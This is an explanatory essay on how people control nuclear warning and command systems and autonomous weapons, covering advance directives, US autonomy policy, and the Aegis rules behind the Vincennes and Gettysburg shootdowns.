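# Control by design and control in the moment in nuclear warning and command

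## What warning and command systems do, and when people can control them

A nuclear warning and command system tells a national leader that an attack may be under way and carries that leader's orders to the forces that hold nuclear weapons. Specialists call it nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, a term that covers sensors, computers, communications, procedures and people. The American system is the best documented. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts more than 250 components in it, which the armed services added piece by piece from the 1950s onwards. The system's design has to meet two conflicting requirements, that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and that they never go off by accident or without that order.

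People can control a nuclear warning and command system long before a crisis. An engineer who decides what pattern of heat counts as a missile launch affects what a general will see on a screen ten years later. Control in advance is human control exercised before a crisis, through design, thresholds, rules, delegated authority or training. Control in the moment is human control during the event, by people who can judge it and change what happens. People disagree about how far control in advance can replace control in the moment, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what happens between a missile's launch and an order to fire back.

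### From a launch to an order

Suppose a missile rises from a silo in Russia. Infrared sensors on American satellites detect the heat of its engines within minutes of liftoff. After the engines burn out, the missile coasts, and large ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain track it.

Ground stations turn these signals into reports. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, describes the procedure from a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for nuclear operations, so some details may have changed. The work has three parts. Detection means picking out a launch from a background that includes the aurora, sun glare and known satellites. Discrimination means using the missile's location and direction to work out whether it threatens the United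 States or its allies. Notification means sending the result to command centres. Software makes many small decisions in this process. For example, each report travels by a fast link and by a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and a program deletes the second copy so that the centre does not process the same report twice.

The reports reach the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters. Staff there check the automated displays by talking to the sensor sites, and add any intelligence they have. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, the resulting assessment combines sensor data with the NORAD commander's judgement of whether the warning is valid. Analysts also weigh the state of international relations. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*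 (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study the Institute for Defense Analyses wrote for the Pentagon at the request of Congress, adds that officers and advisers confer at lower levels first. Many of those conferences never involve the president, and some end because the participants conclude that the warning was false.

If the warning has not been ruled out as false, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the advisers describe the possible attack and the STRATCOM commander explains the options for a response. They can advise the president, but only the president can order a launch, and no one else has to agree.

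The order then travels as an emergency action message, an encrypted instruction sent from the Pentagon, from STRATCOM's centre in Nebraska or, if an attack has destroyed those, from an aircraft. Crews check that the message is authentic and carry it out by a standard procedure. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication (AFDP) 3-72 Nuclear Operations* (2020) requires continuous training and certification in these steps, and it leaves commanders below the president very little room to adjust a nuclear plan. Launch crews have even less discretion, and under the procedure they judge little except whether the message is genuine.

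### Two kinds of sensor

Hot or bright things other than rockets can look like a rocket to an infrared satellite; Hayes notes that the sensors do pick up the afterburners of jet aircraft. Radar detects reflected radio waves, so its false readings have different causes. A single natural event is unlikely to produce false readings in both instruments at the same time and place. The United States therefore seeks confirmation from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar, a practice known as "dual phenomenology".

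Accounts differ on how strict the practice is. The Department of Defense presents the second source as an aid to the people making the assessment. Chambers and colleagues treat it as a requirement for regarding a signal as a viable threat. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, go further, writing that the American system raises an alert only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The safest reading is probably that a single sensor can start an assessment, but commanders normally want both sources before they call something an attack.

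Two-sensor confirmation takes time because the radars detect the missile later than the satellites do. It also guards only against faults in the sensors. Both data streams end up in the same computers, and an error there can get past the check, as one did in 1979 when a test scenario simulating a Soviet attack entered the missile warning system. Design choices can also make the sensor checks less independent. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports Chinese interest in fusing data from different types of sensor, and argues that fusion would undermine the practice of checking each type separately.

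### The minutes available

A missile launched from land in Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis subtracts the time needed for detection, assessment and the launch itself, and finds that the president has at best two or three minutes to weigh the options. The National Security Archive (2019) published a 1975 report from the RAND research institute in which analysts estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. On those figures, roughly twenty of the thirty minutes are taken up by finding out what is happening, assembling the conference and any margin planners keep.

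A ballistic missile covers 2,000 or 3,000 kilometres in about ten to fifteen minutes, so a submarine firing from that distance offshore would leave a president little or no time to launch silo-based missiles before the warheads arrived. A 1968 history of Strategic Air Command, which the Archive released, suggests that firing on warning was the best military response to submarine attacks on American missile silos.

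Launch on warning means firing after sensors detect incoming missiles but before any warhead has exploded. Officials often use "launch under attack" to mean much the same thing. The option exists because silos cannot move, so an attacker may destroy any missile that is not launched in time. American planners wrote such options into the war plan during the Carter and Reagan administrations.

Analysts disagree about how much pressure this puts on a president. Chambers and colleagues accept that the window could be a few minutes, but they point out that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. If an enemy aimed at a small number of silos, hundreds of land-based missiles would remain, along with the bombers and the submarines at sea, so there would be little reason to hurry. Only a massive strike that looked likely to succeed would create strong pressure,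 and they consider such a strike extremely unlikely. Their view is compatible with Lewis's figure of two or three minutes, which is the time in which a president could still fire the silo missiles but may choose not to. A president who did fire them in that time would have had little chance to deliberate. Other nuclear decisions would be slower, and Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that in some scenarios leaders may have days or weeks.

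### Four times at which people exercise control

People can intervene in this sequence at four times, and the first three come before the crisis.

- When the system is designed: engineers can build a warning network from both infrared satellites and radars, so that one kind of false signal does not fill every screen.
- When its settings and rules are chosen: officials can fix the alarm threshold, the strength of evidence at which the system reports an attack, and in doing so they trade missed attacks against false alarms.
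- When crews are trained: exercise planners can vary the scenarios, as those responsible for American NC3 have done in recent years by concentrating less on a single large-scale nuclear attack.
- During the event: the NORAD commander can look at a report that has passed every automatic test and judge it to be wrong.

The boundary between control by design and control in the moment is not always sharp. Hayes found that in the part of the warning network that serves regional forces, an operator in peacetime must take two separate actions to release a missile report, which makes an accidental release less likely. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may reduce that to one. A rule written years ahead therefore leaves a decision about safety to the commander at the time.

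The more familiar terms for human control cover only the last of the four times. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With people out of the loop, it acts and nobody can approve or stop it, as with the program that deletes duplicate reports. The president is in the loop for a nuclear launch, and governments have officially committed to keeping a human there. But "in the loop" doesn't specify who decided what that person would see, how sure the system had to be before showing it, and what responses were ready to choose from.

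### The dispute

The argument for control in advance is largely that designers and planners have months or years to consult specialists, run tests, submit the result to reviewers and start again if it fails. The Air Force says that preparing war-plan options beforehand allows detailed analysis without the time pressure of a crisis, keeps control centralised and shortens the response. A president with three minutes to decide would in practice be choosing from a list of such options, so a good deal of the thinking has to happen earlier or not at all.

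The weakness of control by design is that planners must foresee the situation. Chambers and colleagues write that the builders of the American system optimised it for a large attack by ballistic missiles and bombers, the standard Cold War scenario, but they consider a long conventional war with limited nuclear use more likely today. The warning radars and satellites are also poorly placed to detect cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring vehicles. Review does not correct this kind of error if the reviewers share the designers' assumptions about the threat. Hayes similarly criticises the 2011 instruction for repeatedly requiring "unambiguous" warning, although information in a real crisis usually arrives degraded.

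A person on duty during the event can judge what has actually happened, including things the designers never thought of. That person can consider whether an attack is plausible at the time, or telephone a radar site. But time is short, and people in the command centre see only what machines show them, not the missile itself. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, warns of automation bias, a tendency to trust machines too much that worsens under time pressure, ambiguity and stress. Chambers and colleagues found that most of the people likely to advise a president on nuclear use have had minimal exposure to the process.

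Chambers and colleagues write that people correctly identified every past false missile warning before it came to a presidential decision on nuclear use. This record reflects well on both judgement in the moment and earlier design choices. Without the requirement for a second sensor and a conference, the people on duty would have had less to judge with.

### Interceptors and nuclear strikes

Much of the experience with automatic firing comes from defensive interceptors, missiles that destroy incoming missiles or aircraft. This experience applies only partly to nuclear forces, because the consequences of error are so different.

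If a crew fires an interceptor in response to a false alarm, it wastes an expensive round and has one fewer for the next attack. At worst, it shoots down a friendly aircraft, which is a grave but limited error. If it waits too long, a real missile may hit the ship or city the crew is defending. Delay is usually the worse mistake, so it makes sense to prepare automatic responses and tolerate some false alarms.

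With a nuclear strike, by contrast, a mistaken launch is usually worse than a mistaken delay. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people and bring retaliation, and Lewis notes that nobody can countermand the order once it has gone out. If the country delays by mistake, it may lose its silo-based missiles, but its submarines at sea could still retaliate. Delay has other risks, and Chambers and colleagues worry about an attack that kills the president or cuts the links to the forces, and about a president who hesitates while an enemy prepares further strikes. Still, in most circumstances a country with survivable submarines can recover from waiting but not from starting a nuclear war by mistake.

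American warning practice already reflects the difference. Hayes describes how regional commanders, who face short-range missiles with short flight times, have chosen the fastest possible reports and accepted more false ones, while warning of an attack on the United States itself must leave very little room for error. The same infrared satellites feed both, so the difference comes from people's judgments about how much harm a mistake would do. The United States also separates missile warning from the decision to engage. A witness told Canada's parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that NORAD gives the warning but has no say in whether to engage the missile. US Northern Command makes that decision.

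## Advance control directives: the argument that command can be exercised beforehand

In *Meaningful Human Command*, S. Kate Devitt (2023) argues that a commander can be in command of a machine's actions without being able to follow them as they happen, provided the commander approved them thoroughly enough in advance. Devitt is a philosopher and cognitive scientist who works on autonomous military systems in Australia. She writes about robots and conventional weapons, so her argument needs some care when applied to nuclear forces.

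### The proposal

Devitt starts from the mismatch between machine speed and human attention. A gun that fires at incoming missiles reacts before anyone has understood what is happening. An uncrewed vessel crossing the deep ocean at a few knots has the opposite problem, because so little happens that the person watching it stops paying attention. One person cannot follow all the robots in a swarm at once. Soldiers can practise quick reactions until they are almost automatic, but training cannot speed up the weighing of a hard choice in the same way. Devitt therefore proposes doing that weighing beforehand.

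Her model is the advance care directive, or living will, in which patients set out the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. These documents appeared in the 1970s to let people refuse treatments such as tube feeding near the end of life. Devitt sees them as a legal precedent for an instruction that governs what others do later, in matters of life and death, while the person who gave it remains responsible.

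She also borrows the medical standard for a valid decision, which requires the patient to be mentally capable and properly informed. A directive carries more legal weight if it follows long conversations with doctors than if it follows a single chat. By the same reasoning, a commander who saw only some of the relevant facts has not really authorised anything.

Devitt calls the military counterpart of those conversations advance control planning. The commander works through simulated missions with lawyers, engineers, experienced operators and specialists in decision-making. They slow down a fast system so that people can examine each decision, and speed up a slow one so that people stay attentive. Suppose the system defends a base against drones. The team might spend an hour on an attack that would last ten seconds, pausing whenever the software was about to fire. If the software fired on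 a medical helicopter, they would change its rules and run the attack again. Some existing wargame software also lets planners corrupt the simulated sensor data and delay messages, to see how the system behaves when its information is wrong or late.

The commander then signs an advance control directive. Devitt suggests nine kinds of content:

- a description of the system and its vulnerabilities
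- the terrain, weather and other conditions it is suited to
- the missions and limits the commander authorises
- the legal rules that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for which functions, including the manufacturer
- safety procedures
- plans for recovering a damaged machine
- records for a later review

During the mission, the machine compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and acts within the directive's limits. It sends the commander a record once communications resume. More senior commanders need only a summary of the directive, but Devitt holds that they should generally accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.

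Devitt argues that if it is right to use an autonomous weapon in some case, a directive should set out why and open that reasoning to scrutiny. She doesn't argue that any particular weapon is justified. The US Navy's Aegis warships already use something similar on a small scale, in rules that crews enter before an attack.

### Judgment before deployment

Michael Horowitz argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that armed forces have exercised judgment in advance for decades. Horowitz is a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote American policy on autonomous weapons in 2023. He would drop the phrase "human in the loop" for conventional weapons because it suggests continuous supervision that even ordinary guided missiles don't receive. In his view, the judgment that matters is an informed decision to authorise force, made by an accountable person before the weapon is used.

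One of Horowitz's examples is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected American ships since 1980. An operator can switch on its automatic mode when there are too many incoming threats for a person to handle. He also considers a future air-to-air missile that searches for its own target after launch, with nobody able to overrule it, and an uncrewed aircraft sent out with permission to shoot down enemy bombers wherever it identifies them. In each case he can point to a person who authorised the use of force. He is more cautious about an autonomous tank, because ground combat involves so many kinds of situation and target that designers would struggle to test for them.

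The examples show that someone is responsible each time, but the people responsible know very different amounts. The Phalanx operator switches to automatic during an attack. The commander who sends out the aircraft may decide hours earlier, without knowing which bombers it will meet or what else will be flying nearby. Horowitz's definition covers both decisions but is little help in judging when the commander knows too little for the decision to count as informed.

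Horowitz makes an exception for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the US government promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. Horowitz finds the wording awkward but arguably sensible, given how destructive the weapons are. So his argument can't be used as it stands to defend advance permission for a nuclear strike.

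### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Horowitz's office rewrote the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Its central rule is that designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. The glossary defines an autonomous weapon, a failure and an unintended engagement, but not an appropriate level of judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither this version nor the previous one makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

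The other requirements give the phrase some content. Most of them apply before anyone uses the weapon:

- Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment and know the system's limits.
- Three senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must do so again before the weapon enters service. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

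Other requirements concern control while the weapon is in use. Operators must have a display they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request instructions. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot.

Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks don't need the senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. On a plain reading, the exclusion covers a satellite or a program that estimates whether a nuclear attack has begun, although an error in either could do more harm than any interceptor.

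Even within the Pentagon, people describe the policy differently. An official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Horowitz points out that his office deliberately left those words out of the document.

The wording may also have changed. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. That month the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would make the standard more specific. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a requirement that people be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end its operation and take manual control. The draft would also forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate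 a nuclear weapon. It would thus add control in the moment to a standard that people have been able to meet largely in advance.

### Supervision, tracking and tracing

The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a stricter view than Horowitz. According to Devitt, it holds that people must supervise autonomous weapons effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time, and that no such weapon should select and attack human beings. It takes this position because it believes users struggle to anticipate and limit what these weapons will do. If so, better paperwork before the mission can't fully make up for the loss of supervision during it, because the paperwork relies on the same uncertain predictions.

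*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes a test with two conditions, neither of which depends on whether anyone is watching. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires that its actions can be traced to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

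Control in advance can meet both conditions, so the test is in one way friendlier to Devitt than the Red Cross position is. It also shows where a signed directive could fall short. Imagine that an aircraft leaves with permission to attack bombers, and that the two governments agree a ceasefire an hour later while its radio is jammed. Tracing may be perfect, since the commander understood the aircraft and signed for the mission. Tracking has failed, because the commander now has an overwhelming reason not to attack and the aircraft cannot respond to it. A signature helps with tracing far more than with tracking. (Whether the signer deserves the blame is a separate matter.)

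### How well living wills work

Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to produce the outcomes that matter, and she warns military planners to take it seriously. The best-known critique is *Enough: The Failure of the Living Will* (2004), by Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider. They argue that a living will works only if people write one, know what they will want, state it clearly, get the document to the bedside and have it obeyed. They conclude that living wills fail at every stage.

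Patients' treatment preferences are only moderately stable. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a meta-analysis of eleven studies in which choices stayed the same roughly seven times in ten. Foresight is an even harder problem. Patients choose among treatments they have never had, for illnesses they don't yet have, and Devitt notes that doctors can rarely explore all the combinations of disease and prognosis that might arise.

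The evidence on whether doctors follow the documents is mixed. Danis, Southerland and colleagues (1991) followed nursing-home residents and found that care matched their earlier wishes in 75 percent of the cases where they went to hospital or died. Having a written directive in the medical record made no difference. Silveira, Kim and Langa (2010) studied older Americans who had died after losing the capacity to decide, and found better results among those with living wills. Of those who had asked only for comfort care, 97 percent received it, but only five of the ten who had asked for every possible treatment did. Ten people are too few to settle anything, and the information came from surviving relatives and others who may have misremembered. Still, an instruction to hold back may well be easier to carry out than an instruction to act.

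The most encouraging result for Devitt comes from a randomised trial at an Australian hospital. In Detering, Hancock and colleagues (2010), trained staff talked with some elderly patients about planning their care. Among patients who died within six months, staff knew and followed the wishes of 86 percent of the planning group and 30 percent of the group given ordinary care. The number of deaths was small, but the trial supports Devitt's view that the planning matters more than the form.

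The best reply to the medical evidence is that a machine's directive is already in its software, so nobody has to find it in an emergency. Engineers can also restrict the machine to a few functions and, unlike a patient, rehearse the same scenario thousands of times. Devitt adds that the machine will not have second thoughts about the agreement. This is a good answer to the worry that the directive will be lost or ignored, at least when the software works as intended.

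It is a weaker answer to the other two problems. A machine whose instructions stay the same doesn't help if the commander's wishes change, as they would with the ceasefire. Literal obedience can also make a failure of foresight worse. A doctor who reads a living will can notice that it doesn't fit the patient, and Fagerlin and Schneider recommend that most people appoint a trusted person to decide for them. An autonomous weapon out of contact has no such person. And unlike an illness, an enemy may look for gaps in the weapon's instructions. Devitt's own example is a sensor that reports a truck with 95 percent confidence when it is pointed at cardboard wheels.

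The analogy is also morally limited, because a living will draws its authority from patients' right to decide what happens to their own bodies, and a commander has no comparable right over the people a weapon might kill. Devitt replies to a related objection, that the commander isn't personally in danger, by pointing to the commander's legal liability and risk of lasting psychological harm. These give the commander reason to take care, but they don't supply the consent that makes the medical case persuasive.

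### Conditions for control

A directive could still count as control over a weapon or warning system, not just permission to use it, if it met four conditions.

The first is that the planners foresaw and tested the kind of situation that arises, and that the system holds back in any other. Directive 3000.09 partly provides for this by limiting time and area. Those limits would not prevent every mistake, since a false target can appear in exactly the expected place at the expected time.

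The directive's author also needs the authority to make the decision, enough knowledge of the system to predict how it might fail, and the freedom to refuse. Devitt's planning process is strongest on this requirement. It would be harder to apply to a warning system that stays in service for decades, because the people who understood the original choices retire. Their successors would have to review those choices and approve them in their own name.

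The mandate must also be current. A permission written in peacetime may make no sense in a crisis, or vice versa, so it needs an expiry date and a list of events that cancel it. Devitt intends her directives to cover a specified period, but none of her nine headings is devoted to when permission ends.

Finally, there must be a way to stop the system. How much this matters depends on the time between the authorisation and its effect. Nobody can recall Horowitz's missile, but it flies so briefly that the commander's reasons are unlikely to change before it hits. A standing rule for nuclear forces might go unused for years, and almost every reason for it could disappear in that time. The safest system would do nothing without a fresh order, but an enemy could then disarm it by jamming the radio, and the prospect of fighting without reliable communications is one of the main reasons Horowitz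 gives for wanting autonomous weapons.

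## Aegis warships: engagement rules set before an attack

The captain of an American warship can approve a rule for firing missiles months before an attack and still be on board when it takes effect. The rule goes into Aegis, the combat system that has connected the radars and weapons of US Navy ships since 1983 and now runs on more than eighty of them. Aegis rules are probably the closest equivalent in everyday use to the directives Devitt proposes. The Navy has investigated in detail two occasions when an Aegis ship fired at the wrong aircraft.

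### From radar track to missile

An Aegis radar can search the sky, guide missiles and follow more than 100 objects at the same time. The crew calls each object a track. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a thesis for the US Naval War College, lists what the system uses to classify one:

- whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water
- its range, bearing and altitude
- its course and speed, and how close it will pass to the ship
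- its identity, if the crew or the system has assigned one
- its reply to an identification signal

The identification signal, known as IFF (identification friend or foe), is a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Civilian aircraft answer in what the Navy calls Mode III. Military aircraft can use Mode III too, but they also have their own modes, such as Mode II. A missile gives no answer, and neither does a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

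A computer called Command and Decision checks each track against the ship's doctrine statements, which are if-then rules that the crew enters beforehand. Each rule sets conditions on such things as speed, altitude, bearing, range and identification, and specifies a response. When a track meets all the conditions, Aegis carries out the response, which may be to prepare a shot for someone's approval or to launch a missile.

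### Four settings and a key

In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes four settings that he watched sailors demonstrate at the Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia.

- **Manual:** people carry out the whole engagement.
- **Semi-Auto:** Aegis works out part of the firing solution, and a person decides whether to fire.
- **Auto SM:** Aegis does more of the work, but a person must still act before a missile leaves.
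- **Auto-Special:** Aegis fires at any track that meets the conditions unless a person stops it.

A person is therefore in the loop in every setting except Auto-Special, where the crew is on the loop. A captain can use different settings for different threats, for example Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning.

Whatever the setting, no missile can launch until someone puts a key into the Fire Inhibit Switch and turns it from red to green. At red, the switch cuts off the voltage that would ignite the rocket, so the software cannot fire anything. In the demonstration, a manual shot at a simulated target took less than a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half, and in Auto-Special the missiles launched a few seconds after the key was turned to green. The officer with the key turned it back to red as soon as the missile was away. In the last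 run, the crew let Aegis fire by itself and then destroyed the missile in flight.

Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the centre, told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, as long as one was tested and ready. He wanted people in the loop as much as possible, but a watch team of ten or twelve can miss something when missiles arrive from several directions during a gun battle.

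Montgomery, a Navy commander, thinks this caution has become dangerous. The thesis begins with a fictional attack on a destroyer in the South China Sea whose key is at red. The crew has less than five seconds left when the alarm sounds. A missile at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second, so one first seen thirty kilometres away would arrive before the crew could fire manually, which takes most of a minute. Because the switch delays necessary launches as well as preventing accidental ones, the captain has to judge beforehand which mistake is more likely.

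### Who writes the rules

Work on the rules starts months before a ship sails. The officers and senior enlisted sailors who work with Aegis form a board, which studies the planned missions and the intelligence on the region, then drafts the rules, called doctrine statements, for the captain's approval. When the ship arrives, the crew activates the rules with the Fire Inhibit Switch at red and checks whether any ordinary traffic would have made Aegis fire. The crew also tests how the rules overlap, because a captain may group them into a package that a single button activates in response to a mass attack.

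Only the captain can activate the rules, or delegate that power in writing to the tactical action officer on watch. Galluch had eighteen years' experience and had served on three Aegis ships before he took command of one. Montgomery adds that crews should update the rules when a ship moves to another region, since the threats there will differ. (Army crews who used Patriot missiles in 2003 chose from a handful of modes whose rules other people had written years earlier.)

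These arrangements largely make an advance permission count as control, because the person who approves the rule has the authority, knows the ship, can withdraw the rule at once and will be present when it operates. Foreseeing what the rule will do is harder. Operators told Montgomery that they distrusted the automatic mode partly because they did not fully understand how the statements interact. They also knew that rough air and coastal clutter can make a radar show objects that don't exist or miss ones that do.

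### One rule and three tracks

Suppose a captain expects low-flying missiles from a hostile coast to the north and approves a rule for engaging them. In this hypothetical rule, Aegis is to engage an air track in Auto-Special if the track is within 15 nautical miles, is approaching from the north below 500 feet at more than 450 knots, and has given no friendly identification reply.

| Condition | Sea-skimming missile | Airliner off its route | Friendly fighter, transponder broken |
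|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching from the north | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Within 15 nautical miles | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| Below 500 feet | 30 feet | 12,000 feet | 400 feet |
| Faster than 450 knots | 600 knots | 380 knots | 480 knots |
| No friendly reply | No reply | Civilian code only | No reply |
| Result | Aegis fires | Aegis does not fire | Aegis fires |

The missile would hit the ship in 72 seconds. An automatic response leaves time for a second shot if the first misses, but a manual response might not.

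Aegis does not fire at the airliner because it is too high and too slow. The rule has no condition about routes, so it doesn't matter that the airliner is off course. If the captain had also been worried about attack by aircraft, and had raised the height limit to 15,000 feet and lowered the minimum speed to 350 knots, Aegis would have fired at the airliner. An exemption for civilian transponder codes would protect it, but would also protect any enemy pilot who transmitted one.

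The friendly fighter, which has chased a drone down towards the sea, meets every condition in the rule. An officer who remembered that the fighter was due back might turn the key in time. The captain could instead have exempted a lane for returning aircraft, but an enemy missile might come down the same lane. Each change to the rule reduces one kind of error and increases another, and the captain has to choose without knowing which aircraft will appear.

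### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had recorded the airliner's track on tape, second by second. *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) compared those tapes with what the crew said they had seen.

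The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The flight was 27 minutes late. It climbed normally inside its air corridor, with its transponder sending a civilian code, and headed towards the ship.

The first serious mistake was reporting the airliner as an F-14 fighter. An operator aimed an IFF query at the aircraft over the airport and left the query aimed there for almost ninety seconds while the aircraft flew on. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far, and a military aircraft on the ground may have answered in Mode II. The operator attributed this reply to the airliner, although Aegis had recorded only the civilian code for that track. A sailor checked the airline timetable but, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, found no flight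 listed, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and Dubai was in a different time zone. Another member of the team stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it.

The second mistake concerned altitude. Aegis measured the airliner at 9,200 feet when it was 22 nautical miles away, about 11,000 feet at 15 miles and 12,370 feet at 12. From about that point the sailor who passed on track information reported that it was descending and speeding up, and was shouting by the end. The officer who advised the captain on air defence relayed these reports without looking at his screen, which showed the airliner climbing.

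Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. He had intended to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited. He launched two missiles when it was about 10 miles away and had not answered repeated radio warnings. They hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, while it was still climbing.

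Navy medical specialists suggested that the sailor had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is already sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The error persisted after the attack, and later that day the Vincennes reported a descending fighter to headquarters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving outside its corridor.

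Fogarty concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He also found that Rogers had acted prudently on what people told him, and recommended no punishment. General George Crist of US Central Command thought the last altitude report may have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked.

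The radar worked correctly and the crew made the mistakes, but earlier design choices had made those mistakes easier to make. The large display in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time. The IFF query did not follow the selected track unless the operator moved it by hand. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look at changing both. He also noted that the Navy's tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft were designed mainly for the open ocean, whereas the Vincennes was close to a busy airport.

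Scharre argues that more automation might have helped, since a well-written doctrine statement should not have made the ship fire at an airliner on a commercial route with a civilian code. That is plausible but depends heavily on the wording. Under the invented rule above, the ship would not have fired at Flight 655, but a rule aimed at unidentified aircraft approaching from Bandar Abbas could have led it to shoot the airliner down sooner. A rule can also use a track's identity as a condition, and the crew had entered this track as an F-14, so a rule that relied on that entry would have repeated their error faster.

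### The Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew mistook them for cruise missiles from the Houthi movement in Yemen, which had been attacking the ships that night. The cruiser's first missile destroyed an F/A-18 Super Hornet moments after its two crew members ejected, and both survived. Its second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

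The Navy published its investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the night's errors. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF system had failed intermittently during the deployment, as had Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was not working, so they had no reason to discount a missing reply. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the ship fired. The radar aircraft overhead also had faults.

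The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defence it was coordinating. It had rejoined the group three days earlier and had not taken part in planning that day's air strikes on Yemen. During the engagement, crew members disagreed about what they were firing at and ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

Investigators judged the captain more harshly than Fogarty had judged Rogers. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* quotes their finding that the decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They held that he could have understood and reduced the equipment and training problems beforehand, but added that people at several levels could have prevented the shooting. The Navy removed him from command a little over a month after the shooting.

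These accounts describe a captain's decision to fire and do not suggest that Aegis fired by itself. It is hard to say whether a doctrine statement would have done better than the captain. A rule aimed at fast missiles would probably not have applied to a jet slowing to land. But the Houthis were also sending drones, and a rule covering slower targets would have had to rely on the same broken identification system as the crew.

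Navy officials told reporters that the IFF software problem was not confined to the Gettysburg or to cruisers. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, an earlier report by Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that identical machines can all fail in the same way at once, while people in the same situation tend to make different mistakes. Captains who write their own doctrine statements preserve some of that variety, although the whole fleet runs the statements on the same software.

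### What a nuclear warning system lacks

Scharre presents the Aegis community as a high-reliability organisation, one that operates complicated and dangerous equipment with very few accidents. Its members train intensively, expect things to go wrong and study their near misses. When he wrote, nearly thirty years had passed without another disaster like the Vincennes. The Gettysburg shooting ended that run, and it happened in the kind of combat that he had warned peacetime practice could not reproduce. The overall record is still good, given that more than thirty American surface warships had taken part in sustained fighting by the time the Navy published its findings. However, it depends on conditions that nuclear forces only partly share.

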